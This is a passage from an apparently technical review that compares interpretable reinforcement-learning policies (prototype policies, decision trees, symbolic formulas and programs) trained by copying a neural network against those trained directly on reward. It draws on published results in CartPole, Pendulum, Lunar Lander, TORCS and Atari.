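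Comparisons of returns across studies need to account for each policy's inputs. Bipedal Walker appears both in Akrour and colleagues' experiments and in those of Vamshi and Yang. The reward-trained prototypes came close to the neural network only when there were 20 of them, while the copied wrappers equalled their black box with far fewer. But the copied policy compares features that a trained network has already computed, whereas the reward-trained policy uses raw readings such as joint angles and speeds. This difference could explain the whole result, so these experiments don't establish that copying is the better way to train prototypes.

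### What a match with a black box leaves open

When a reward-trained policy matches a black box, its form loses no return relative to that black box, but a copy might have done just as well. Suppose the safe road in the ledge example now gives 1 point per step, the same as the ledge. The teacher still takes the ledge and earns 10. A student trained on reward can take the road and also earn 10. A copy would earn 10 too if the student's class can walk the ledge without slipping, but only 5.86 if the student slips once in ten steps. A table of returns for the black box and the reward-trained policy would look the same in both cases.

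To help tell the two cases apart, a researcher could run the reward-trained policy and the black box on the same states and measure how often they choose the same action. Near-perfect agreement would mean that the policy class contains something close to the black box, so behaviour cloning should do well. Low agreement would be less informative, because the class might contain both a policy that solves the task as the black box does and a different one that earns as much reward.

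These studies also include tasks, such as Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, on which copied prototype policies have already matched their black boxes. If both methods reach the black box's return, the result doesn't show which is better, so comparing them requires tasks or policy sizes where at least one falls short.

Akrour and colleagues' small policies would be a good place to compare copying with training on reward, since policies with ten prototypes on the raw state clearly perform worse than a network. Training a policy of the same form to copy the TRPO network would show whether that gap is smaller or larger without the reward. The prototype search could stay the same, because it never used the reward directly.

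SMOSE on HalfCheetah would make an even simpler test. The standard SAC network, which scores 11,810 there, could serve as the teacher. The eight controllers and the router could stay the same, with only the loss changed from reward to imitation. If the copy scored more than the 7,310 that SMOSE reached with reward training, reward training must have missed better policies in the same class. If it scored much less, copying would be the worse way to get a readable policy on that task.

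## Decision trees trained both ways

None of the prototype studies trained the same policy class both ways, but researchers have done so with decision trees. Trees suit the comparison because their size is easy to fix. An engineer can limit two trees to eight leaves each, then train one to copy a network and the other on reward. The two policies are about equally easy to read, and any difference in return comes from the training.

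A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state. Each test compares one number in the state with a threshold, and the result determines which test comes next, until the path ends at a leaf, which holds an action. A tree of depth three applies at most three tests to any one state, and has at most seven tests and eight leaves, or 15 nodes. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, show a tree with four leaves for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The tree tests which way the pole is turning and which way it leans, and pushes the cart in the direction of the lean.

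### Hard and soft trees

The CartPole tree is hard, which means that each test sends a state down exactly one branch. A soft tree sends it down both branches in different proportions. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of taking the right-hand branch at test $i$ as

$$p_i(s)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i\cdot s+b_i)\big),$$

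where $w_i$ holds one weight for each number in the state, $b_i$ is a constant, $\beta$ sets how sharp the split is, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Each leaf contributes to the decision in proportion to the probability of reaching it. A small change in a weight now changes the policy slightly, so gradient descent can train the tree on reward.

Soft trees are much harder to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) shows a soft tree for CartPole whose first test depends on $-1.14s_0-0.30s_1+0.94s_2+0.11s_3+0.99$. A hard tree for the same task starts by checking whether $s_3\le-0.8$. A reader of the soft tree also has to follow every path at once.

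Engineers therefore often harden the tree after training, so that each test uses one number, each state follows one branch and each leaf gives one action. The hardened tree can perform much worse. If a state goes 55 per cent to the right and 45 per cent to the left, the soft tree blends the actions from both sides, but the hardened tree uses only the right side. In experiments by Marton and colleagues, hardening cut the return from 500 to 128 in CartPole and from −310 to −1,343 in Pendulum, where the agent must swing an arm up and hold it there. Hard trees of modest size can earn the full 500 in CartPole, so that loss comes from the training method, which improved the soft tree by gradient descent but never trained the hardened one.

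### How VIPER copies a network

VIPER, the tree-copying method that several earlier comparisons used as a baseline, comes from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted policies that software could check for safety, so their trees could be larger than a person would care to read. The method needs a trained teacher and its value estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the teacher acts from then on. It works in rounds:

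1. Run the current policy for several episodes. In the first round this is the teacher, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label every visited state with the teacher's action and add these pairs to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the whole collection, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight $w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V(s)$ is the return the teacher expects from that state.
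4. Grow a new tree on this training set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time and always takes the one that best separates the teacher's actions.

After the last round, the engineer keeps the tree that did best in cross-validation. The method takes the labelling of the student's own states from DAgger, and Bastani and colleagues added the weights. If the ball in Pong is far away and every action leads to an expected 10 points, the state has a weight of 0 and is not used to grow the tree. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the wrong move would lower the expected score from 10 to 9, the weight is 1.

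The weights made the trees much smaller in Pong, where the state is seven numbers. Bastani and colleagues' tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while plain DAgger's needed 7,967. For a score of 20, their tree needed 127 nodes and plain DAgger's needed 3,459. On the running robot HalfCheetah, their tree earned 4,014 compared with its teacher's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes.

On other tasks, the weights seem to make little difference for trees small enough to read. With depth-five trees, Marton and colleagues measured scores of 457 with the weights and 446 without them in CartPole, and −200 with them and −197 without them in Lunar Lander. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also describes the two methods as performing similarly for small trees.

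### Scoring each action by its cost

VIPER's weight depends on the worst action available, not on the action the student takes. Suppose a car can steer left for an expected 10 points, go straight for 9.9, or steer right and crash for 0. The teacher steers left. The state's weight is 10, so a tree that goes straight receives the same penalty as one that crashes.

The advantage objective of Li and colleagues removes this flaw. The advantage $A_B(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the return gained or lost by taking action $a$ once and then letting the teacher continue. In the example it is −0.1 for going straight and −10 for steering right. Advantages are useful because they add up to the whole difference in return:

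$$J(\pi_L)=J(\pi_B)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_L}\left[\sum_{t}A_B(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The sum covers the states that the student visits, but Li and colleagues wanted to train from recordings of the teacher alone. They used the teacher's states instead, which is a good approximation only if the student behaves much like the teacher. To keep it close, they added a penalty for disagreement, so the tree minimises

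$$\sum_{s\in D}\left[-A_B(s,\pi_L(s))+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi_L(s)\ne\pi_B(s)\}\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded states and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They compared this objective with behaviour cloning at equal tree sizes, averaging ten runs. The size limits seem to count tests only, since a single leaf would push the cart one way forever and could not earn 70 points.

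| Largest number of tests | CartPole, cloning | CartPole, advantage only | CartPole, advantage and penalty | Mountain Car, cloning | Mountain Car, advantage and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 14.8 | 56.7 | −117.4 | −116.5 |
| 3 | 175.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 | −118.3 | −118.4 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 112.5 | 194.0 | −107.7 | −105.3 |
| 15 | 176.9 | 168.3 | 192.0 | −111.1 | −105.3 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 199.2 | 194.7 | −105.5 | −100.0 |
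| 63 | 190.8 | 171.1 | 186.9 | −95.0 | −96.6 |

The CartPole teacher earns 200 points. In a tree with seven tests, cloning falls 32 points short of that and the combined objective falls 6 short, so the combined objective recovers about four-fifths of what cloning loses. With 15 tests it recovers about two-thirds, and with 1, 3 or 63 tests it gives no improvement. Training on the advantage alone fails badly for the smallest trees, which soon reach states the teacher doesn't visit. In Mountain Car, the combined objective gains between 2 and 6 points at the middle sizes, and in Acrobot it comes out ahead at four of the six sizes.

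These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ and kept the one with the best return. The combined objective also raised the return on two larger tasks, each with about 200 numbers in the state. The return rose from 187.7 to 195.2 in a commercial fighting game, where the teacher earned 194.2, and from 15.4 to 16.0 in a driving simulator, where the teacher earned 16.6. The spreads are larger than these differences.

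### Training a hard tree on reward

A hard tree has no useful gradient, but two recent methods avoid this problem without softening the final policy. One of them, Vos and Verwer's Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, the current tree acts for 10,000 steps, and a neural critic estimates which actions turned out better than expected. DTPO then calculates how the action probabilities in each visited state should shift, and grows a new tree from scratch to predict the shifted probabilities.

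Suppose the single leaf gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each. Pushing left worked better when the pole leaned left, so the target probability for left rises to 0.6 in those states and falls to 0.4 in states where the pole leaned right. The new tree can fit both targets by testing the pole's angle. The gradient changes the targets, so it never has to pass through a threshold. DTPO keeps the new tree only if it improves the objective. Every ten rounds it tests a version that always takes the most probable action, and after 1,500 rounds it returns the best such version.

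SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, adjusts a single tree throughout training. It makes each test in the tree by rounding a smooth function to a yes-or-no answer. The tree acts on the rounded answers, but the method calculates gradients as if there were no rounding. This makes the gradients approximate, but the policy that collects the reward is always the same tree that a person will read.

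Training of this kind is fragile because changing the first test can send most states down a different path. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training proceeds. On a scale where the full method scores 0.99, keeping the batch size constant lowers the score to 0.37, and replacing the neural critic with a tree lowers it to 0.08. A poor result from reward training may therefore be due more to such details than to the use of trees.

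A third approach gives each leaf a small linear formula, which suits continuous controls such as steering. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* reports returns competitive with deep networks, including in six driving scenarios and in two more with realistic lane layouts. A tree with formulas in its leaves can represent more policies than a tree with fixed actions, so if it beat a copied tree with fixed actions, the advantage could come from the formulas, the training method, or both.

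### SYMPOL against copied trees

Marton and colleagues trained every method five times and tested each resulting policy on five episodes. To train the trees that copy a black-box agent, they used a version of DAgger without VIPER's sample weights.

| | Average nodes | CartPole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car (continuous) | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL, depth up to 7 | 50.5 | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
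| Copied, depth up to 5 | 60.3 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Copied, depth up to 8 | 291.6 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Soft tree made hard | 16.5 | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Neural network | – | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

The Pendulum result limits how much of the copy's loss can come from the tree form. Every depth-seven tree also counts as a depth-eight tree, so the best depth-eight tree earns at least SYMPOL's −323. The depth-eight copy earns 663 less than the network, and at least 531 of that comes from the training method and at most 132 from the form. The same reasoning is less informative in Lunar Lander, where the copy's total loss is 391, with at least 93 from training and at most 298 from the form.

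Marton and colleagues say SYMPOL has no "information loss", which they measure by comparing the policy optimised in training with the policy a person reads. SYMPOL uses the same tree for both, so the loss is zero by construction. The tree can still perform worse than a network, as in Lunar Lander, where it scores 298 points lower.

In five small grid-world puzzles, both kinds of tree did equally well on three, and SYMPOL was clearly better on the other two. In one of those two, where the agent starts in a random place, SYMPOL scored 0.964 and the network 0.963, but the depth-eight copy scored only 0.845. In the other, which has a larger field of lava to cross, the copy imitated the network well, but the network performed poorly, scoring 0.760 to the copy's 0.799.

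A high-scoring teacher can also be hard to copy. When Marton and colleagues trained the CartPole network with a different algorithm, Advantage Actor-Critic, it still scored 500, but the depth-eight copy's score fell from 476 to 223. They suspect that the new teacher's behaviour was less settled, though they didn't test this.

### DTPO against VIPER

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, using three random seeds and trees with at most 16 leaves for both methods. VIPER copied a Deep Q-Network, a neural network trained to estimate the value of each action. VIPER had the higher average on 10 tasks and DTPO on 7, though several differences are within the margin of error. The table lists seven tasks where the methods differ clearly.

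| | Copied tree (VIPER) | Its teacher | Reward-trained tree (DTPO) | Network trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (two actions) | −207 | −154 | −628 | −149 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Frozen Lake, 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Computer network (tree-shaped) | 4,843 | 4,840 | 5,412 | 5,506 |
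| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

In 3D navigation, the tiger game and the computer-network task, the copy matched or beat a poor teacher. The same happened in CartPole, where the teacher earned 306, the copy 367 and DTPO 494. Copying still loses return in these cases, but a better teacher might be enough to prevent it. Only tic-tac-toe shows a clear loss from the copying itself. The teacher earned 0.98 and the copy 0.67, a loss of 0.31. DTPO trained a tree with 16 leaves that earned 0.86, so at least 0.19 of that loss comes from the training method.

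Reward training failed for different reasons on the largest frozen lake and in Pendulum. The largest lake, a bigger version of the slippery ice grid, gives a reward only at the far side, and a network trained with PPO, the algorithm DTPO is based on, did even worse there than DTPO. In Pendulum the PPO network did very well, so DTPO must have scored 421 points below the copied tree because of how it trains trees.

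On Pendulum, reward training did far better than copying in SYMPOL but far worse in DTPO. The tasks differ slightly, as SYMPOL's version allows any torque, while DTPO's allows only full torque to the left or right. A copied tree may do worse with continuous torque because a leaf that covers both strong left and strong right pushes can average them to nearly zero. With only two actions, the leaf has to choose one. The methods and teachers also differed, so neither result shows which approach is better for trees in general.

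### The best tree of a given size

The 2023 comparison with the best trees of depth three avoids the problem of bad teachers, because Vos and Verwer gave VIPER the true optimal policy and its exact values to copy. Their search for the best tree uses integer programming, in which a solver maximises a weighted sum while some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The main unknown, $x_{s,a}$, is how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. If $R_{s,a}$ is the average reward for doing so, the solver maximises

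$$\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}R_{s,a}.$$

One set of constraints keeps the frequencies consistent with the task by requiring the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, allowing for the starting state and the discount. Another set makes the policy a tree. Every node must use exactly one test, every leaf must have exactly one action, and $x_{s,a}$ must be zero unless state $s$ ends in a leaf with action $a$. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no tree of that size gets more reward than the one it found.

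On the seven tasks where it finished, restricting the policy to a small tree lowers the score by 0.01 on average, on a scale from random play (0) to the unrestricted optimum (1). VIPER's training lowers it by 0.16 on average. Almost all of that loss comes from the exclusive-or task (0.66) and two frozen lakes (0.29 and 0.12). On the other four tasks, the copy loses at most 0.02.

The loss on the exclusive-or task comes from how CART grows trees, not from imitation. The best depth-three tree earns the full 1.00 there, so a tree that copied the teacher perfectly in the states that matter would also earn 1.00. CART didn't find such a tree because it adds one test at a time, and on an exclusive-or the first test shows no benefit until the second is added. A better tree-growing algorithm could remove this loss without using reward.

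The frozen lakes show a problem with imitation itself. On the 12-by-12 lake, VIPER's copy scored 0.19, while the best tree the solver found in two hours scored 0.68. Vos and Verwer plotted 10,000 attempts by each. VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves for the right-hand part of the lake, which the teacher often crosses but the tree never reached. That left too few leaves to avoid the holes on the other side. VIPER keeps the states from all earlier rounds, including the teacher's, so the final tree is still trained to give correct answers in places it never visits.

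On tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, the solver's tree scored only 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER's scored 0.80. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) proposes a search that needs only a simulator and tries out trees with thresholds from a fixed grid. With 100 possible tests, two actions and three tests per tree, there are about 16 million trees of one shape, but the search can skip many of them. For example, if a tested number never fell between 1 and 2 during an attempt, moving the threshold from 1 to 2 would change nothing, so the search doesn't need to run that tree. The method requires a simulator without randomness, and its guarantee covers only the chosen thresholds and starting states.

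### Small copies that reach the maximum

In some tasks, copying a network into a small tree loses no reward. Dahlin and colleagues used plain behaviour cloning, without DAgger or value estimates, to copy a CartPole network with 38,531 parameters into hard trees of depth two to nine. All the trees except the one of depth three reached the maximum score of 200, within the confidence intervals. The smallest tree with a mean of 200 had three tests, each with one threshold. Bastani and colleagues scored 200 in their version of the task with a tree that had a single test.

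CartPole is an easy case, and these two studies used versions that stop after 200 steps. Marton and colleagues point out that the newer version lasts 500 steps, which leaves more time for a slightly unstable policy to drop the pole. In their experiments, VIPER earned 457 to 480 on the newer version. Small trees can still solve it, and Vos and Verwer came close to the maximum with a tree of four leaves.

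Dahlin and colleagues' trees also matched their teachers on harder tasks, but they had to be bigger. In Mountain Car, the tree needed a depth of seven, and the teacher's score of −154 was not strong. In Car Racing, trees that tested the brightness of single pixels matched the network from a depth of 16 on one track and 20 on a set of three tracks, which is too deep for anyone to read. The car always started from the same point on the same tracks, so these trees may have memorised the views.

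### A reward-training method that misses simple trees

Training on reward can fail even when a tiny tree would be perfect. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) introduced a way to train trees with ordinary neural networks. At each step, the agent either takes a real action or incurs a small penalty to test whether one number in the state is above a threshold. The policy's only input is the test results so far, so its tests and actions form a tree. The critic may use the full state.

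Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, tried this on seven toy problems. Each had 16 points to sort into two classes, and a tree with three tests could sort them perfectly. They ran two standard algorithms five times on each problem, and neither consistently found the best tree. By replacing parts of the method with exact calculations, they traced most of the failure to using neural networks to approximate the policy or its values.

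These were classification problems with no sequence of actions, so they don't test for errors that build up over an episode. The reward favoured the best tree in every problem, but the algorithms still failed to find it, so a correct objective isn't enough to guarantee the best tree. DTPO and SYMPOL don't hide the state in this way, so this weakness doesn't apply to them.

### Pruning a large copy

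An engineer can copy an agent into a large decision tree and then prune it, instead of copying it directly into a small one. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On most tasks the copies earned about as much reward as their teachers, and in Lunar Lander the copy earned more (233 compared with 149). The exceptions were HalfCheetah, where the copy earned 5,023 and the teacher 8,898, and Walker2d, where the copy earned 1,815 and the teacher 3,917.

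Their best pruning method runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, and removes a batch of the least used ones. It then measures the smaller tree's return. A rarely used node may still prevent a crash, so if the return has dropped too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing half of it. The final tree combines the two training methods, using imitation to build the tree and reward to choose which parts to keep.

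In the version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power, the full tree earned 236.5. With 126 leaves it earned 163.5, but with 32 leaves it earned 206.4, above the 200 that counts as a solution. Returns vary so much between episodes (by about 90 to 160 points) that the higher return with 32 leaves may be partly luck. In CartPole, pruning reduced the tree to six leaves with no loss of return.

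Earlier Lunar Lander trees were about the same size as the 32-leaf tree but scored much lower. Marton and colleagues' depth-five copies had about 30 leaves and earned −197, and SYMPOL's tree had about 28 and earned −57. The comparison is rough because the tasks, teachers and permitted depths differed, but a gap of more than 250 points between trees of similar size suggests that small trees can fly the lander reasonably well and that neither earlier training method found such trees. Ringer and Tokic did not train small trees directly for comparison, so the benefit of pruning over copying at the final size is unknown.

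### How the result changes with tree size

The 2024 study by Vos and Verwer reuses all 13 tasks from 2023, one in an easier form, and allows 16 leaves instead of eight. The table shows the four tasks where the eight-leaf copy scored at least 0.1 below the best tree found and the 16-leaf copy had a good teacher. The eight-leaf scores are scaled from random to optimal, while the 16-leaf scores are plain returns, so scores are best compared within each pair.

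| | Copy with 8 leaves | Best tree found with 8 leaves | Copy with 16 leaves | Teacher of the 16-leaf copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Frozen Lake, 12×12 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.34 | 1.00 | 996.7 | 996.7 |

On these four tasks, copying with eight leaves loses between 0.12 and 0.66. With 16 leaves, the copies match their teachers almost exactly. The teachers differed between the two cases, and a learned network may be easier to copy than an exact optimum. But the theory predicts this pattern, because doubling the leaves brings the policy class closer to containing the teacher.

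At around eight leaves, direct optimisation is the better choice if the task is small enough for exact search. At 16 leaves, copying usually does at least as well as DTPO when the teacher is good, and much better when rewards are rare. Reward training does better when the teacher is poor. It also does better in tic-tac-toe, where the state has 27 numbers and 16 leaves are too few to follow a good teacher. With SYMPOL, reward training keeps its advantage in trees of about 50 nodes on Pendulum with continuous torque and on some puzzles with random starts. At 128 leaves, Vos and Verwer found little difference between DTPO and VIPER on average.

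The comparison is incomplete for the harder walking and running robots. Copied trees with 1,024 leaves lose almost half of the teacher's return on HalfCheetah and more than half on Walker2d. Neither DTPO nor SYMPOL has been run on these robots, so the loss could come from the tree form, copying, or both.

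## Formulas and programs trained by copying, by reward and by both

A decision tree with a fixed action at each leaf can only jump between actions, so it suits discrete controls such as buttons better than continuous ones such as a steering wheel. A one-line formula can change its output smoothly, and a short program can switch between several formulas. Researchers have trained formulas and programs by copying a network and by searching for high reward, and some methods do both in one training run.

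### One-line policies

In the mountain car task, the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, found a policy that does this with the formula

$$a=\dot\rho ,$$

where $\dot\rho$ is the car's velocity and $a$ is the engine's force, between −1 and 1. The engine pushes in whichever direction the car is already moving. Researchers call a policy written as a formula a symbolic policy. Symbolic regression is the search for a short formula that fits a set of data. If the data are a network's states and actions, symbolic regression is a form of behaviour cloning.

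A programmatic policy is a short program, which can also contain conditions and ready-made controllers. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, print one for the accelerator of a simulated racing car:

$$\text{if } |\text{TrackPos}|<0.011\ \text{ then } \text{PID}(\text{RPM},\,0.45)\ \text{ else } \text{PID}(\text{RPM},\,0.39).$$

A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up three terms based on the current error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. Three more constants, the same in both branches, set the weights of these terms. The program aims for a higher engine speed when the car is close to the middle of the track.

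An engineer can tune the numbers in such a policy in small steps, but choosing between operators such as addition and division is a discrete search. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, Qiu and Zhu (2022) present a method that needs no teacher network and name this search as one of the main obstacles to programmatic policies. Copying makes each candidate program easier to score, because the search can compare its output with recorded actions, whereas scoring it on reward requires running it in the task environment.

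### Evolving formulas on return or on a network's actions

Hein and colleagues were thinking of gas and wind turbines, where it is undesirable for a learning agent to try random actions, so they worked from recorded data. For mountain car and for balancing a pole on a cart, they used 10,000 recorded steps of random behaviour to train small neural networks to predict the next state and the reward. Together, these networks formed a world model that they used in place of the real system.

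The search for formulas used genetic programming, which starts with random formulas and scores each one. The better ones survive and swap parts with each other, the best ones also get small random changes to their constants, and new random formulas make up 30 per cent of the next generation. After 1,000 generations, the search returns the best formula at each level of complexity. Each variable, number or plus sign adds 1 to a formula's complexity, each division adds 2 and each "if" adds 5. A neural policy for mountain car would have a complexity of 1,581.

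Hein and colleagues ran this search with two scores. The reward version ran each formula in the world model and added up the rewards. For the copying version, they trained a neural policy in the same world model, then scored each formula by how closely its output matched the neural policy's actions. They ran each version ten times, gave the copying version a population ten times as large, and tested formulas of equal complexity on the true system.

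On mountain car, the copies did almost as well as the reward-trained formulas. On pole balancing, they did worse at nearly every level of complexity, and their results varied much more between runs. The third task, the Industrial Benchmark, simulates a plant with random and delayed effects. It has three controls, and the policy can use six sensor readings from each of the last 30 time steps, or 180 numbers. The copies failed completely on this task, while the reward-trained formulas had a lower median penalty than the neural policy from complexity 11 upwards. The reward-trained formulas also did better than the neural policy on pole balancing from about the same complexity.

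Formulas of that size did at least as well as the networks on the last two tasks, so the copies did worse there only because of how they were trained. Hein and colleagues suspect the pole-balancing network's outputs were too irregular for a short formula to fit. They also think the networks had learned to exploit errors in the world model, which short formulas had too little freedom to do. If so, the copies were imitating behaviour that was partly wrong.

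This study used the simplest kind of copying, though, in which the formulas learned only from states the teacher had visited, with no DAgger rounds. For the Industrial Benchmark, Hein and colleagues also evolved a separate formula for each of the three controls and combined those with the smallest errors, so the search never tested whether the three worked well together. A better copying method might have narrowed the gap.

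### Direct search with a network's help

Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced evolutionary search with a neural network that writes formulas one symbol at a time. The network learns from the returns its formulas earn, and training emphasizes the best formulas because an engineer will deploy only one. Searching for formulas for several controls at once is harder, so in those tasks they started from a trained neural policy and replaced its controls with formulas one by one.

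Across eight tasks, the formulas had a better average rank and a better average normalised return than seven deep reinforcement-learning algorithms. They may have done worse on individual tasks, but overall, writing the policy as a formula did not reduce performance relative to standard networks. This result is not entirely a success for reward training without a teacher, because the policies with several controls began as networks.

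*S-REINFORCE* (2023) uses the term "objective mismatch" for training a formula to imitate and then judging it by its return. Searching directly for formulas with high returns avoids the mismatch, but exploring enough of them with a reasonable amount of computation is hard. As a compromise, *S-REINFORCE* fits formulas to a network while the network is still learning from reward.

### Alternating reward and imitation

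PROPEL, the method of Verma and colleagues, uses reward to improve a program without ever computing a gradient for the program itself. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Take the current program $\pi$ and add a neural network $f$ that makes small corrections, so that the combined policy is $h(s)=\pi(s)+\lambda f(s)$, with $\lambda$ a small constant.
2. Train $f$ on the task reward and leave $\pi$ unchanged.
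3. Search for a new program that imitates the combined policy, using DAgger.
4. Discard the network and start the next cycle from the new program.

The teacher in each cycle is the student's own program with a small correction, so it should usually stay close to something a program can express. In the ledge example, a program that already took the safe road would get a teacher that also took the road. But small corrections mostly lead to nearby improvements, so a program on the road might never find the ledge route, even if it could follow it.

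Verma and colleagues prove that after $T$ cycles the programs' average cost (negative return) exceeds that of the best program in the class by at most the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}+\epsilon}+\beta ,$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the reward gradient, $\epsilon$ the error of the imitation step, and $\beta$ any systematic error in the gradient. Imitation errors from separate cycles don't build up. Because the comparison is with the best program in the class, this is a direct bound on what the training method loses, averaged over the cycles.

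However, the proof relies on the strong assumption that a policy that averages the actions of two others never performs worse than those two do on average. This can fail in driving, because if one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the averaged policy hits it.

### Taking the reward steps away

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with 29 sensor inputs, five tracks and 25 runs per track. They compared it with NDPS, which produces programs, and VIPER, which produces trees. Both methods copy a finished network once, which amounts to PROPEL without the reward steps. The main PROPEL runs began from a slow hand-written controller instead of a network, so they differ from NDPS and VIPER in their starting point as well as their use of reward. Another set of PROPEL runs gives a fairer comparison because it began from networks trained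 with DDPG, the algorithm that also produced the teachers for NDPS and VIPER.

| Median lap time in seconds | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (DDPG) | 78.8 | 89.7 | 101.1 | crash | crash |
| Hand-written controller | 312.9 | 322.6 | 244.2 | 340.3 | 402.9 |
| Program copied once (NDPS) | 108.3 | 126.8 | 163.3 | crash | crash |
| Program, PROPEL from a network | 97.8 | 108.1 | 140.5 | crash | crash |
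| Program, PROPEL from the controller | 93.7 | 119.2 | 147.3 | 124.6 | 256.6 |
| Tree copied once (VIPER) | 83.6 | 87.5 | 110.6 | crash | crash |
| Tree, PROPEL from a network | 78.5 | 85.5 | crash | crash | crash |
| Tree, PROPEL from the controller | 78.3 | 79.4 | 109.8 | 118.8 | 236.0 |

"Crash" means the car failed to finish a lap in more than half of the runs. On the first three tracks, the copied programs were 29, 37 and 62 seconds slower than the network. With a network as the starting point in both cases, adding the reward steps made the programs 10, 19 and 23 seconds faster, recovering 36 to 51 per cent of the loss. A crash counts as an infinite lap time, so some of this gain in the median may reflect fewer crashes rather than faster driving.

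The reward steps helped trees less. They saved 5 seconds on G-Track and 2 on E-Road, but on Aalborg the share of runs that crashed rose from 40 to 56 per cent. On the two hardest tracks, the network itself crashed in 68 and 92 per cent of runs, and every policy that started from it crashed just as often. Reward steps can apparently improve a policy copied from a decent teacher, but they didn't make up for a bad one. The hand-written controller was several times slower than a good network, but it never crashed, and policies that started from it did far better on those two tracks.

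Verma and colleagues also tested the methods on two simpler tasks. On mountain car with continuous force, the network earned 97.2, the copied program 67.0 and the PROPEL program 95.6. The copy fell 30.2 short of the network, and at least 28.7 of that gap therefore came from the training method. On pendulum, the returns in the same order were −132.7, −435.7 and −187.7, so the training method accounts for at least 248 of the 303 points lost. These bounds hold even though PROPEL partly relies on imitation.

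The copying baseline on mountain car may have been weak. VIPER's tree earned 64.9 there, while Marton and colleagues' copied trees earned 96 to 97 on a continuous version of the task. Verma and colleagues stopped every episode after 200 steps, which may have made their version of the task harder.

They also tested each policy on tracks it had not trained on. Of the 20 combinations of training track and new track, the median run finished a lap on 10 with programs, 5 with trees and 2 with networks. The simplest policies performed best when conditions changed, as did the evolved formulas, which beat their networks on the true system but not usually in the world model. However, these programs and trees had started from a robust controller, which may explain part of their advantage.

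### A formula that copies a network still in training

Atari games add the problem of identifying objects from pixels, because a formula over raw pixels would be unreadable. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIGHT, which learns to locate the objects on the screen and to write a formula over their coordinates.

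A trained neural agent first supplies 10,000 frames of play, and two existing vision models mark and track the objects in them. A smaller network, the perception module, learns to predict the objects' coordinates from the image. Then two policies train together. A neural actor reads the perception module's internal features, plays the game and learns from the reward. A formula actor reads only the predicted coordinates and learns to match the neural actor's action probabilities. A penalty pushes most of the formula actor's weights to zero.

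Luo and colleagues describe INSIGHT's formulas as learned from rewards, but the formula actor's loss measures only how well it imitates the teacher. Reward affects the formula actor indirectly, by improving the teacher and by adjusting the perception module that both actors share. INSIGHT therefore still trains its formulas by copying, but unlike in ordinary copying, the teacher is learning at the same time.

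The table gives returns after 10 million steps, averaged over three runs. The second network reads the predicted coordinates instead of the internal features. The last column is for the formula search of Landajuela and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues ran on coordinates from INSIGHT's pre-trained perception module.

| | INSIGHT's formula | Network | Network on coordinates | Direct formula search |
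|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 | −1 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 | 355 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 | 41 |
| Qbert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 | 558 |
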